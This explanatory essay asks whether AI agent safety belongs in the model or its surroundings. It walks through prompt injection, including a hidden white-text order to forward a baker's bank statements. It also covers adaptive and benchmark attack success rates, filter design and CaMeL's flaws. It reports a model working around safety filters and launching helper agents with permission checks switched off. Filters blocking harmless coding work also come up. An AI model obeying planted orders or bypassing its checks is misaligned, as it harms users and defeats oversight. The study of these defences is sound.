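# Should AI safety be secured in the model or in the environment it acts in?

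## The question, the terms and the two positions

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop so that it can read outside content and take actions, such as searching a mailbox, booking a train or moving money. An agent can do harm because its user wants it to, because an outsider has tricked it, or because it makes a mistake. Engineers can guard against these harms on the model side, by training the model to behave well and filtering its inputs and outputs. They can also work on the environment side, leaving the model as it is and changing the program that runs it, the access keys it holds, the websites and services it uses, and the rules those services share.

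Almost everyone who builds agents puts some safeguards in the model and some in its environment. The dispute is over which to rely on more, and a good deal of money and legal duty depends on the answer. A company that trusts its model's training may give the agent full access to a bank account, while one that doesn't will want the bank to refuse certain payments, which someone must persuade the bank to do.

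### Paying an invoice

Suppose a woman who runs a small bakery types to her agent, "Pay the plumber's invoice that came this week." The program around the model, called the agent software, passes her sentence to the model with a list of tools, the operations the model may request: search the mailbox, open a message, make a payment. A language model produces text, so it requests a tool by writing a short structured order, known as a tool call. The model first calls for a search of the mailbox, and the agent software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes a call to open the right message, finds an amount of £480 and an account number in it, and writes a call to make the payment.

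Each call reaches the outside world through an API (application programming interface), the set of operations that a service offers to other programs. The mail provider and the bank each have one. The bank's API sends the money if the order carries a valid key, whether a person, an accounting package or a language model wrote the order.

Now an attacker sends the baker an email. Below some ordinary business chat, it contains a line in white letters on a white background that tells AI assistants to forward the last three bank statements to an address given below it. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. It can work because the model receives the baker's request and the attacker's line as one run of text. Agent software can mark who wrote each part, and developers can train a model to respect the marks,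 but they have to measure how reliably it does so.

Prompt injection differs from plain fraud in that it gives the agent instructions, while a forged invoice with the wrong account number only contains false information, which would fool a tired human just as well. A model immune to every injected instruction might still pay the forged invoice, because nothing in the inbox need show that the number is false. The plumber knows his own account number, the bank may know whose account it is, and the baker may have paid him before, but the model has only the email.

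### Five places to put a safeguard

| Place | What it could do for the baker | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Teach the model to ignore orders that arrive inside emails | The model's developer |
| The developer's filters | Scan the model's input and output, and block what looks like an attack | The model's developer, as long as the model runs on its servers |
| Agent software | Ask the baker to confirm any payment to a new account | Whoever builds the agent: sometimes the model's developer, often another company |
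| The service the agent acts on | Refuse payments above a limit, or to payees she has not approved | The bank, the mail provider, the owner of a website |
| Shared standards and law | Fix a common way to prove that she consented, and settle who bears the loss | Standards bodies, payment networks, legislatures, courts |

The top two rows are the model side. Much of the training is fine-tuning, which *On the Lack of Phishing Misuse Prevention in Public Artificial Intelligence Tools* describes as further training on extra data, such as malicious questions paired with safe answers. The same paper likens a filter to a firewall, which blocks data on the way in or out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses both training and filters, and concedes that both guard against dangerous outputs but leave the knowledge stored in the model unchanged.

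Anyone who downloads an open model, one whose developer has published the numbers that training produced, gets the effects of that training but not the filters that run on the developer's servers. For this reason, an essay on the blog Educated Guesswork argues against expecting much from model-side safety against skilled attackers, who can turn to open models whenever hosted ones refuse. It recommends working on the downstream effects of misuse instead.

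The other three rows are the environment side, and they have much less in common. Agent software belongs to the company that builds the agent, which can add a confirmation step for every baker who uses it within a day. The bank, the mail provider and the plumber's website belong to neither the agent's developer nor its user. They make up the third-party environment, and changing it requires the consent of its owners, who may number in the millions and may gain nothing from the change. Securing the environment can therefore take anywhere from a week at one firm to a decade across the whole web.

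*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary, usually with the parts the designer controls inside and the environment outside. If the boundary is too small, some risks the designer is responsible for never get attention, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things they have no power to change. For example, an agent builder has drawn the boundary too large if their safety plan depends on every website behaving well.

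### Fitting the surroundings to the machine

Engineers have long shaped surroundings to suit machines of limited abilities. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) calls this enveloping. The term comes from robotics, where an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. One of his examples is the dishwasher, a robot that comes with its envelope. It doesn't need to see or grip the plates because it is a closed box with racks that hold each plate where the water will hit it.

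Factories did the same inside their buildings, and Floridi claimed that the practice had since spread beyond them. He argued that drones and driverless vehicles were moving about with less trouble because people had made the surroundings more suitable for them, not because real machine intelligence had arrived. In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi (2013) added the examples of e-commerce and financial markets, where all the relevant data may be machine-readable and programs can decide and act in fractions of a second. The bank's API is part of an envelope in this sense.

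Floridi's idea of an envelope needs some care when applied to agent safety, because he was explaining how unintelligent machines succeed, while the worry about agents is that capable ones will do damage. Unlike a dishwasher, an agent can also be persuaded to do damage by a message someone sends it. Current agents can often find their way around websites built for people, so they need an envelope less than his machines did in order to work at all. The case for giving them one now has to rest more heavily on safety.

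He also noted that people may end up adjusting to their machines because that is the best or only way to make the machines work. This drawback comes up whenever someone proposes to rebuild the web for agents.

### What the model cannot see

Floridi wrote about machines that were too simple for the world around them. The main argument for the environment side now starts from a different limitation, which is that a model may be intelligent enough and still lack the facts it needs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter.

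Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside the model, at the points downstream where attackers put its output to use. They reason that whether a piece of work does harm often depends on facts outside the request, which an adversary can withhold. The developer must then train the model either to do the work for everyone, adversaries included, or to refuse everyone. Better training does not solve this, they argue, because helping is the right response given the facts the model has.

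The essay's clearest case is phishing. An email warns of an urgent project deadline and asks the recipient to open a link. Honest people send emails like that all the time. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A mail scanner can at least check the link against a list of known bad addresses. The essay says such scanners have become pretty good over a couple of decades, but it gives no figures.

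Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes how its journalists asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for a phishing email aimed at the elderly. Grok wrote an appeal from a fake charity which declared that "every senior deserves dignity and joy in their golden years", then offered wording to make the pitch more urgent. The reporters had said they wanted phishing, which was all a properly trained model needed to know to refuse, so the failure was in the model. Training can stop fraudsters who state their purpose, but if the reporters had asked only for a warm fundraising letter to pensioners, any model willing to help real charities would have written much the same text.

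The model side can recover some of the missing facts by other means. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) addresses the same problem, noting that safety systems usually infer context from the content of the request, which the adversary wrote. It proposes verifying the user instead, through institutional affiliation or know-your-customer checks like those banks run. That could work well for virology, where relatively few people have good reason to ask the alarming questions, but it would do little for email, which everybody has good reason to write.

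Traditional safety engineering supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that it assesses a product in its place of use. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force, because frail people move unpredictably. The same robot in a factory mostly needs a way for maintenance staff to disable its autonomy before they start work. Some standards do let engineers assess a component out of context, and one of the three authors advised on such a case, a flat electric motor for cars. This proved difficult because the engineers had to analyse every layout a car might have: a motor at each wheel, one on the back axle and two in front, or motors for the rear wheels only. A general-purpose model has many more possible uses than a motor, so assessing it out of context would be harder still.

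The argument so far concerns misuse, where the user is the adversary, which the baker is not. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument probably also applies to many other failures, including prompt injection, "though less strongly", but they don't elaborate. Two cases from the baker's inbox suggest where it applies and where it doesn't. The hidden order to forward her bank statements is in the model's input, right beside her request, so in principle the model has what it needs to treat that line as content rather than an instruction. But the input may contain nothing that shows whether the account number on an invoice is really the plumber's. Training could deal with the injected order, but for the forged number it could at most get the model to stop and check with someone who knows.

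### When the text is the harm

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to the essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He concluded that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

Put that way, the two sides disagree only about how large the exceptions are. Narayanan and Kapoor allow some, and they say outright that aligning models (training them towards the intended behaviour) is not useless. A correction to their essay suggests that the exceptions are larger than its title implies. Their list includes sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them next, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. It originally included intimate images of people who had not consented, but a reader objected that a model can't tell whether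 the person consented, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and removed the item. They added, however, that many developers refuse to generate nudes at all and that this is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would not be.

That footnote is a large concession. It means a model that lacks context can still be made safe by having it refuse, though it will then refuse honest users too. Developers accept this for nudes, where the burden on honest users is low enough, but it would be absurd for emails. Every other kind of content falls somewhere in between and has to be argued case by case, which is more or less what O'Keefe said.

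Dangerous knowledge is the hard case because the environment can do so little to contain it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen spread more easily and gets a good answer. There is no tool call for the agent software to block and no bank to decline the transaction. The answer is the only output, and the user learns it by reading it. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay firmly on the environment side, describes a toy system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". As the essay says, that deployment is safe however clever the model inside it is. But its safety comes from restricting the output, and a chatbot that answers any question in free text would no longer be a chatbot under such a restriction.

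Narayanan and Kapoor did not count this as an exception. They argued that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were getting the raw materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. A model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests, they wrote, to be sure of giving a bioterrorist no help. Their argument helps identify other places to put defences, such as laboratories and reagent suppliers, which are also part of the environment, though not the digital part. But their estimate of how much a model adds is based on what models could do in 2024, and models have improved enormously since.

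The available safeguards depend on who the attacker is. When an outsider attacks the baker, she, her bank and the agent's builder all want the attack to fail, and each can add a safeguard. When the user is the attacker, he may have written the agent software himself, and if he runs an open model he has no filters to get past. The remaining safeguards are then whatever training he has not undone, the services he must go through, and the law. O'Keefe's later work addresses this problem in the model. His proposal for "law-following AI", as summarised in his newsletter *Jural Networks*, is that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they serve ask for them.

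### Resilience, and its price

Narayanan and Kapoor have since widened their claim. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat alignment as one part of a broad set of defences. They call resilience, roughly society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harms that get through, the most neglected part. They also call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their argument depends on their expectation that highly capable models will remain widely available. If that happens, somebody will always have a model without safeguards, and only defences that do not depend on the model will work against that person. The essay announces a new research organisation and presents resilience as one of its founding theses, so the claim about resilience is a position still to be tested.

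Resilience places a heavy burden on people who did not build the models, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in their 2024 essay. For example, any photograph could now be synthetic, so looking realistic no longer proves that a picture is authentic, and everyone has to relearn how to judge what they see online. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as one of dozens of such adaptations. They think developers have a moral duty to share the burden but that the law has no way to make them, which is a problem for the theory of liability.

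Securing the model can reduce risk in more uses than securing any one environment. Its supporters, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that work done at training and release can reduce risk across the many uses that follow. The essay leans towards the critics and warns against perfecting one component when the harm comes from several. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, although hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure had contributed to the deaths along with the broken levee. The warning applies equally to environments, since a flawless payment API would not stop a bank customer's statements from being sent out by email.

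### Five questions for any safeguard

A training run and a banking rule are hard to compare directly. These questions apply to both.

1. What does it secure? A list of approved payees protects the baker's money and does nothing for her privacy.

2. How strong is the assurance? *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* imagines a charity whose agent has instructions not to disclose donor records, and which leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. The charity can say that it saw no leak and that the agent passed. It cannot yet say that the agent will not leak in use, still less that it cannot. Even if the tests were a fair random sample of real use, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 (at 95 per cent confidence), and attackers do not send fair samples. If the agent's database key cannot open the donor records in the first place, the charity can make a much stronger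 claim, provided the database enforces the limit.

3. Who must act? It may be one developer, a handful of banks, or every owner of a website.

4. Who pays? This is often a different party from the one who benefits. A shopkeeper may spend a month adapting a site so that somebody else's agent can use it safely.

5. What happens where nobody acts? A model's training goes with it to every site it visits, including those whose owners have never heard of agents. A bank's payee check covers that bank. If the baker's agent pays through another service that has no such check, she is back to relying on the agent software and the model.

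## Training models to resist planted instructions

Training requires less from other parties than any other safeguard. If a developer can teach its model to ignore the white-on-white instruction in the baker's inbox, her bank and her mail provider don't have to do anything, and every other agent built on that model gets the same protection. The strength of that protection depends on how often the training fails. One developer, Anthropic, now publishes enough figures to debate that failure rate.

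### Practice, and two kinds of filter

Developers mostly train models to resist planted instructions by giving them practice cases. Each case pairs a user's request with an email, web page or tool result that contains someone else's instruction. The model attempts the task, and training makes answers that complete the user's task more likely and answers that follow the planted instruction less likely. After many thousands of cases, the model usually ignores planted instructions, including ones worded differently from any in its training.

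At best, training makes a model usually resist planted instructions. Databases had a similar weakness when visitors to a website could type commands into a box that asked for their name. Programmers fixed it by sending the database a command with a blank in it, then sending the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command. A language model receives instructions and data through the same input, although some designs, such as CaMeL, try to separate them in the agent software. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to mark untrusted text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. This marking, like a website's own warning that strangers wrote a passage, makes untrusted text easier for the model to recognize, but it only works if the model acts on it.

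Trainers also run out of good practice cases, because a model soon learns to resist the attacks they thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by practising against each other. OpenAI says it built the attacker because red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system before criminals do, had become a bottleneck, and because its latest models already scored so well on the common tests that the tests were no longer informative. OpenAI uses the weaknesses that GPT-Red finds to repair its models before release.

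Developers then add filters around the trained model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released to the public in September, describes two. An incoming filter inspects each tool result before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like a planted order. An outgoing filter examines the model's tool calls and blocks the ones that look dangerous. In the baker's case, the incoming filter might flag the white text. If it didn't, the outgoing filter might still stop an email with three bank statements attached. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode and has made it the default in Claude Code, its programming agent.

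Anthropic reasons that an attack would have to defeat both filters independently. If each filter missed one attack in ten, for unrelated reasons, only one in a hundred would get past both. But the reasons may well be related. A planted line asking the agent to send the statements to "our new accountant" could look like ordinary business on the way in and on the way out. Anthropic doesn't report how often both filters miss the same attack.

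The filters also work only if the agent doesn't bypass them. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters against misuse, it found rare cases where the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks. In very rare cases, the model launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task.

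### Fixed attacks

Researchers usually measure this by the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate means little without a description of the attacker, because a real attacker can study the defence and adjust to it, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its rules). Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. The developers of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero because they had tested against attacks that predated the defences.

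Models have improved greatly since then, at least against attacks that do not adapt. The best-known test comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack leading models with planted text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a team from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, describe the competition that supplied the test's attacks. Gray Swan removed duplicate entries and kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models. In the 37 scenarios they cover, the attacker tries to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

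Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time. The success rate rose to 0.7 per cent for an attacker with 10 attempts and 1.0 per cent for one with 15. For Fable 5, released in June, the figures were 0.6, 4.9 and 6.5 per cent. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 per cent of the time against most of the others. A baker whose agent runs on one of those models has much weaker protection in the same inbox, and she may not know which model her agent uses.

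Gray Swan ran the Claude models without any filter designed for prompt injection, so the result mostly reflects training. But Anthropic's misuse filters, which screen for hacking and dangerous biology, stayed on. When one is triggered, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers the request instead. This happened in 23 per cent of Fable 5.1's runs but made no visible difference: one attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that an older model answered, and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered.

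The benchmark favours new models. Competitors tailored their attacks to the models they were attacking, so those models do worse on it, and Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison for that reason. None of the 1,804 attacks was tailored to Fable 5.1, so its 0.1 per cent rate is for attacks built to beat other models.

Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the November version of Fable keeps strong safeguards against misuse. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for quick, repetitive work. This matters because many businesses will run their agents on the cheapest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. In separate tests of models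 as agents, however, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A developer can evidently make a model better at resisting planted instructions without making it better at refusing a harmful user.

### Fifteen tries

Even when the success rate per attempt is low, repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one will succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Fable 5, with *p* at 0.6 per cent, the formula gives 1 − 0.994¹⁵, or 8.6 per cent, for 15 attempts, while Gray Swan measured 6.5 per cent.

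The gap probably arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that seven scenarios in eight never give way, and that each attempt on the eighth succeeds 4.8 per cent of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.6 per cent, as measured. Fifteen attempts break the weak scenario about 52 per cent of the time, which averages to 6.5 per cent across all eight. The same calculation for ten attempts gives 4.9 per cent, which also matches what Gray Swan found. Other mixtures would fit the figures too, so the share of weak scenarios may not be exactly one in eight.

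The effect is clearer in an older model with a higher attack success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. A hundred strong attacks therefore all failed 37 per cent of the time, rather than the expected 1 per cent or so.

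An average like this is a poor guide for any one user. If the baker's work resembles the strong scenarios, an attacker can email her all year without succeeding. If it resembles the weak one in the example, he has about an even chance of having succeeded after 14 emails.

The 0.6 per cent figure calls for some caution because it conflicts with Anthropic's breakdown of Fable 5's results on this benchmark by which model answered. The breakdown gives rates of 1.13 per cent for the older model and 1.43 per cent for Fable 5 itself. The overall rate can't be an average of those two, since it is lower than both, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. At the higher rates, 15 independent attempts would have a 16 to 19 per cent chance of at least one success, so the gap to explain would be larger.

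An attacker can also write once to many people instead of 15 times to the baker. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes. The thousand results would not be independent, because every copy of a model has had the same training. A message that hijacks one agent will tend to hijack others doing similar work, so many losses would occur together. PYMNTS, reporting on an earlier Anthropic test in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 1 per cent of the time, described that rate as a meaningful risk.

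### An attacker that learns

Gray Swan also sells an automated attacker called Shade, which improves through repeated trials, with some help from people. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Without the injection filters, 9.26 per cent of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With the incoming filter switched on, 2.05 per cent of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 18 scenarios.

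The filter reduced the danger by 78 per cent when measured by attempts, and by 42 per cent when measured by scenarios. Which measure matters depends on how many times the attacker can try. The first is roughly right for a spammer who gets one try at each target, while the second is closer for someone who can keep attacking a single company and needs to get in only once.

This result mostly reflects the older Opus 4.8, which answered 95 per cent of the requests because coding scenarios so often set off the filter against hacking. Shade succeeded in 9.77 per cent of those. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In this test, a safeguard against harmful users sent requests to a model that outsiders could hijack more easily. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

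Those 369 requests do not establish that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune to planted instructions. Even if they were a random sample, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.8 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). They were not random, because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and those left may have carried the milder attacks.

Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 56.87 per cent of attempts on Fable 5.1 and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios. The incoming filter cut the success rate to 12.80 per cent, but 36 scenarios still broke. All of the successes again came through the older model, which answered about 64 per cent of requests, while Fable 5.1 withstood all 2,826 that it handled directly. This is stronger evidence for the newer model than the earlier 369 requests,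 though the filter had done the same sorting beforehand. Customers get the two models in combination, so the older model's failures still affect them.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive stress test rather than a forecast. Its attackers practise on the test's own scenarios, whereas a real attacker doesn't know how his target has set up her agent and risks detection each time he tries. That is a fair point about the baker, whose inbox no stranger can see, but it is weaker for widely used products. Anyone can subscribe to the same coding agent, build a plausible project around it and rehearse attacks in private for as long as they like. The realistic success rate for a determined attacker probably lies between the benchmark's 0.1 per cent and Shade's 57 per cent, a range that should concern anyone deciding whether to give an agent their bank login.

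### One model, several scores

Claude Opus 5's measured resistance to planted instructions depends on how the test is run. When Anthropic released the model, attackers had a success rate of 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September the rate was 4.8 per cent. By then the benchmark had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had begun to report results with the misuse filters on, which meant that Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests meant for Opus 5. The rate for Opus 4.8 on the earlier version of the benchmark had been 5.5 per cent. The published figures do not show how much of the rise came from harder attacks and how much from the use of Opus 4.8.

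Shade moved the score much further. The first version succeeded in 2.68 per cent of its coding attempts on Opus 5, and the stronger version succeeded in 90.93 per cent. In this case some of the successful attacks were on Opus 5 itself. A reader who saw only the first figure would have thought the model fairly safe for coding work, but the higher rate required no change to the model.

Gray Swan found that it had wrongly reported some runs as "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. A default setting had changed, which left reasoning optional for the model in those runs. The September figures correct the error.

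Tests of browser agents, which read and act on web pages, have produced the most encouraging results. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without filters and 0.5 per cent with them, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's figures. The Decoder later reported that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In September Anthropic published results for 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attackers hijacked Fable 5.1 in 10 scenarios and Opus 5 in 7 with the filters off, but hijacked neither model with auto mode on.

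Zero out of 110 is a very good result, but the true rate could be nearly 3 per cent of scenarios, even if the 110 were a fair sample of what attackers will try. The sample was not entirely fair, because professional red-teamers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on the newer ones, so nobody in this test was adapting the attacks to auto mode.

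A measured attack success rate of 0 per cent can be misleading. After a commissioned test found that rate, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported rates of 60 to 80 per cent in a small targeted test of his own. A small test cannot establish the true rate, but even one successful attack shows that it is above zero.

OpenAI publishes less about prompt injection. VentureBeat found that the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered it in a single section, on attacks that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI did concede in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

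### Coding, tools and screens

The tests cover several kinds of agent. Coding agents read and change software. Tool-using agents call services such as mail or payments through their APIs. Computer-use agents look at screenshots, then click and type as a person would. Browser agents work on web pages, which they may see as pictures or read as text. These are the September results for Fable 5.1.

| Kind of work | Gray Swan's fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | Other tests, without injection filters | Same tests, with filters |
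|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.3% | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios (first Shade) | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Tool use | 0.0% | No separate test | No separate test |
| Screen control | 4.1% | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios (Shade) | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Not in the benchmark | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios (reused attacks) | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The fixed attacks make screen control look the most vulnerable and coding look nearly safe, while Shade gives the opposite order. Both results can be right because they come from different attacks on different scenarios. Shade may be better at coding attacks than at screen attacks. The older model also answered almost all of the coding requests in Shade's test, compared with 10 per cent of the screen requests. These results therefore don't establish whether a coding agent is safer than one that controls a screen.

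Comparisons over time within one kind of work are a little safer. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.6 through the screen in 17.8 per cent of single attempts and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent with filters. Seven months later Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. The tests were not identical, but only a very large difference between them could account for a fall of that size. In coding, the attackers' success rate rose from 0 per cent for Opus 4.6 to the September figures. Nothing suggests that the newer models got worse at resisting the same attacks, so it is more likely that the attackers got better.

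The tool-use row is closest to what the baker's agent does, and it has the best score on the fixed attacks. But Anthropic reports no adaptive test for tool use.

### Who bears the cost

The developer pays for most of this work, including the practice cases, the automated attackers, the competitions and the computing that a filter uses each time it inspects a tool result. Only a handful of companies have to act, and they can spread the expense over all their customers. The training carries over to any product that uses the model, but the filters may not. Anthropic describes them as features of its own products, so a company that builds its own agent around the same model has to check which of them it gets.

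Filters sometimes stop or divert honest work. Anthropic accepts that the misuse filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, but says they do so less often than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards fired in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, which is the same model, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Paddo attributes the loss to filters against hacking that fired on tasks that involved no hacking. If the benchmark is any guide, programmers are probably affected more than other users, since about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs there were diverted to an older model.

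Those drawbacks come from guarding against harmful users, so they shouldn't be attributed to defenses against prompt injection. Anthropic reports how many attacks its injection filters stop, but not how often they raise false alarms. The false-alarm rate is important because a filter that blocked everything would also stop every attack.

Training can also make a model leave out text it should have processed, which is harder to notice. *SecFid*, a project on measuring this problem, gives the example of a user who asks a model to translate product reviews into Spanish. One sentence in the reviews tells the reader to ignore the others and call the product terrible. A hijacked model obeys the sentence. A model that works properly translates it along with everything else. But a model may also omit it, leaving the user with an incomplete translation. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*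 (2026) explains that the usual measures miss this, because an attack success rate counts the incomplete translation as a success for the defence.

The baker's inbox is full of instructions from customers, such as "Make it two dozen, and leave out the nuts." If the agent has learned to ignore instructions in emails and drops that line from its summary, a customer with an allergy could get a cake with nuts. An attack success rate would not include this failure, because nobody attacked the baker.

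## Constraining actions in the agent's software

A company that builds agents can assume that planted instructions will sometimes fool the model, and write software that limits the damage. The best-known design for this is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), described by Debenedetti and colleagues in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper. CaMeL wraps existing models in ordinary software, so a company can adopt it without waiting for a bank, a mail provider or the model's developer to change anything.

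CaMeL develops an idea from Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection. In 2023 he proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never reads emails or web pages. A quarantined model reads them but has no tools.

### Sending Bob his document

Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using an example from the original paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to replace Bob's address with the attacker's.

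1. The privileged model receives the user's sentence and a description of the tools. Without seeing the notes, it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, email it to that address.
2. An interpreter, the software that carries out the program line by line, fetches the notes and attaches a label recording where they came from and who may read them. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities. In computer security, a capability is a token or label that grants a specific right over a specific object, and the word has nothing to do with a model's skill.
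3. The interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model and asks for Bob's email address. The model returns the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the privileged model, and labels it as coming from the notes. A value computed from several others inherits all their sources, and only people who may read every one of them may read the result.
5. The program calls for the email. Before sending it, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool, which is a Python function, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A sensible policy lets the email go if the recipient is on a list the user trusts. The attacker isn't, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

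Willison's original pair of models would have sent the document, because nothing in his design checked the address. Both designs would have stopped a cruder attack, such as a planted instruction to delete the user's files, because the quarantined model had no tool for deleting them and the program had no line that deleted anything.

However, if Bob's real address also appears only in the notes, it gets the same label as the false one. The interpreter stops in both cases, and the user has to recognise the right address. The label shows where an address came from, which is often a good clue to whether it is genuine but does not prove it.

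### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity as the requirement that an agent's tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted content may affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't add a branch. CaMeL also guarantees that every call satisfies the policies, whatever they are. An agent with no policies would still email Bob's document to the attacker while following its plan.

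The plan itself can allow too much. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL without policies on a task that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the attacker could use the file to select the tool the attack needed while staying within the plan.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in the interpreter's labelling. The interpreter labelled an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into longer text. Secrets could also leak through lines of code that never ran. For example, a program might mark every customer as rich and then remove the mark from anyone whose secret balance is below a threshold. For a rich customer the removal never runs, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret, and the program can email it to anyone.

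Programmers can fix such errors, and Garby and colleagues went further by building an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that secret inputs cannot affect what an outsider sees, except through whether the program finishes. This is a far stronger assurance than any attack success rate, but somebody must still label the sources correctly and put the checks on the right tools.

The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: one to coordinate, one to read a database of job applicants, and one to send messages. They asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to send a copy to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated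 the request as coming from its user and added the extra email to its own plan. To prevent this, the researchers pass instructions and data between agents separately. With that change, no attack succeeded in 949 attempts on each of five models.

### How many tasks it still finishes

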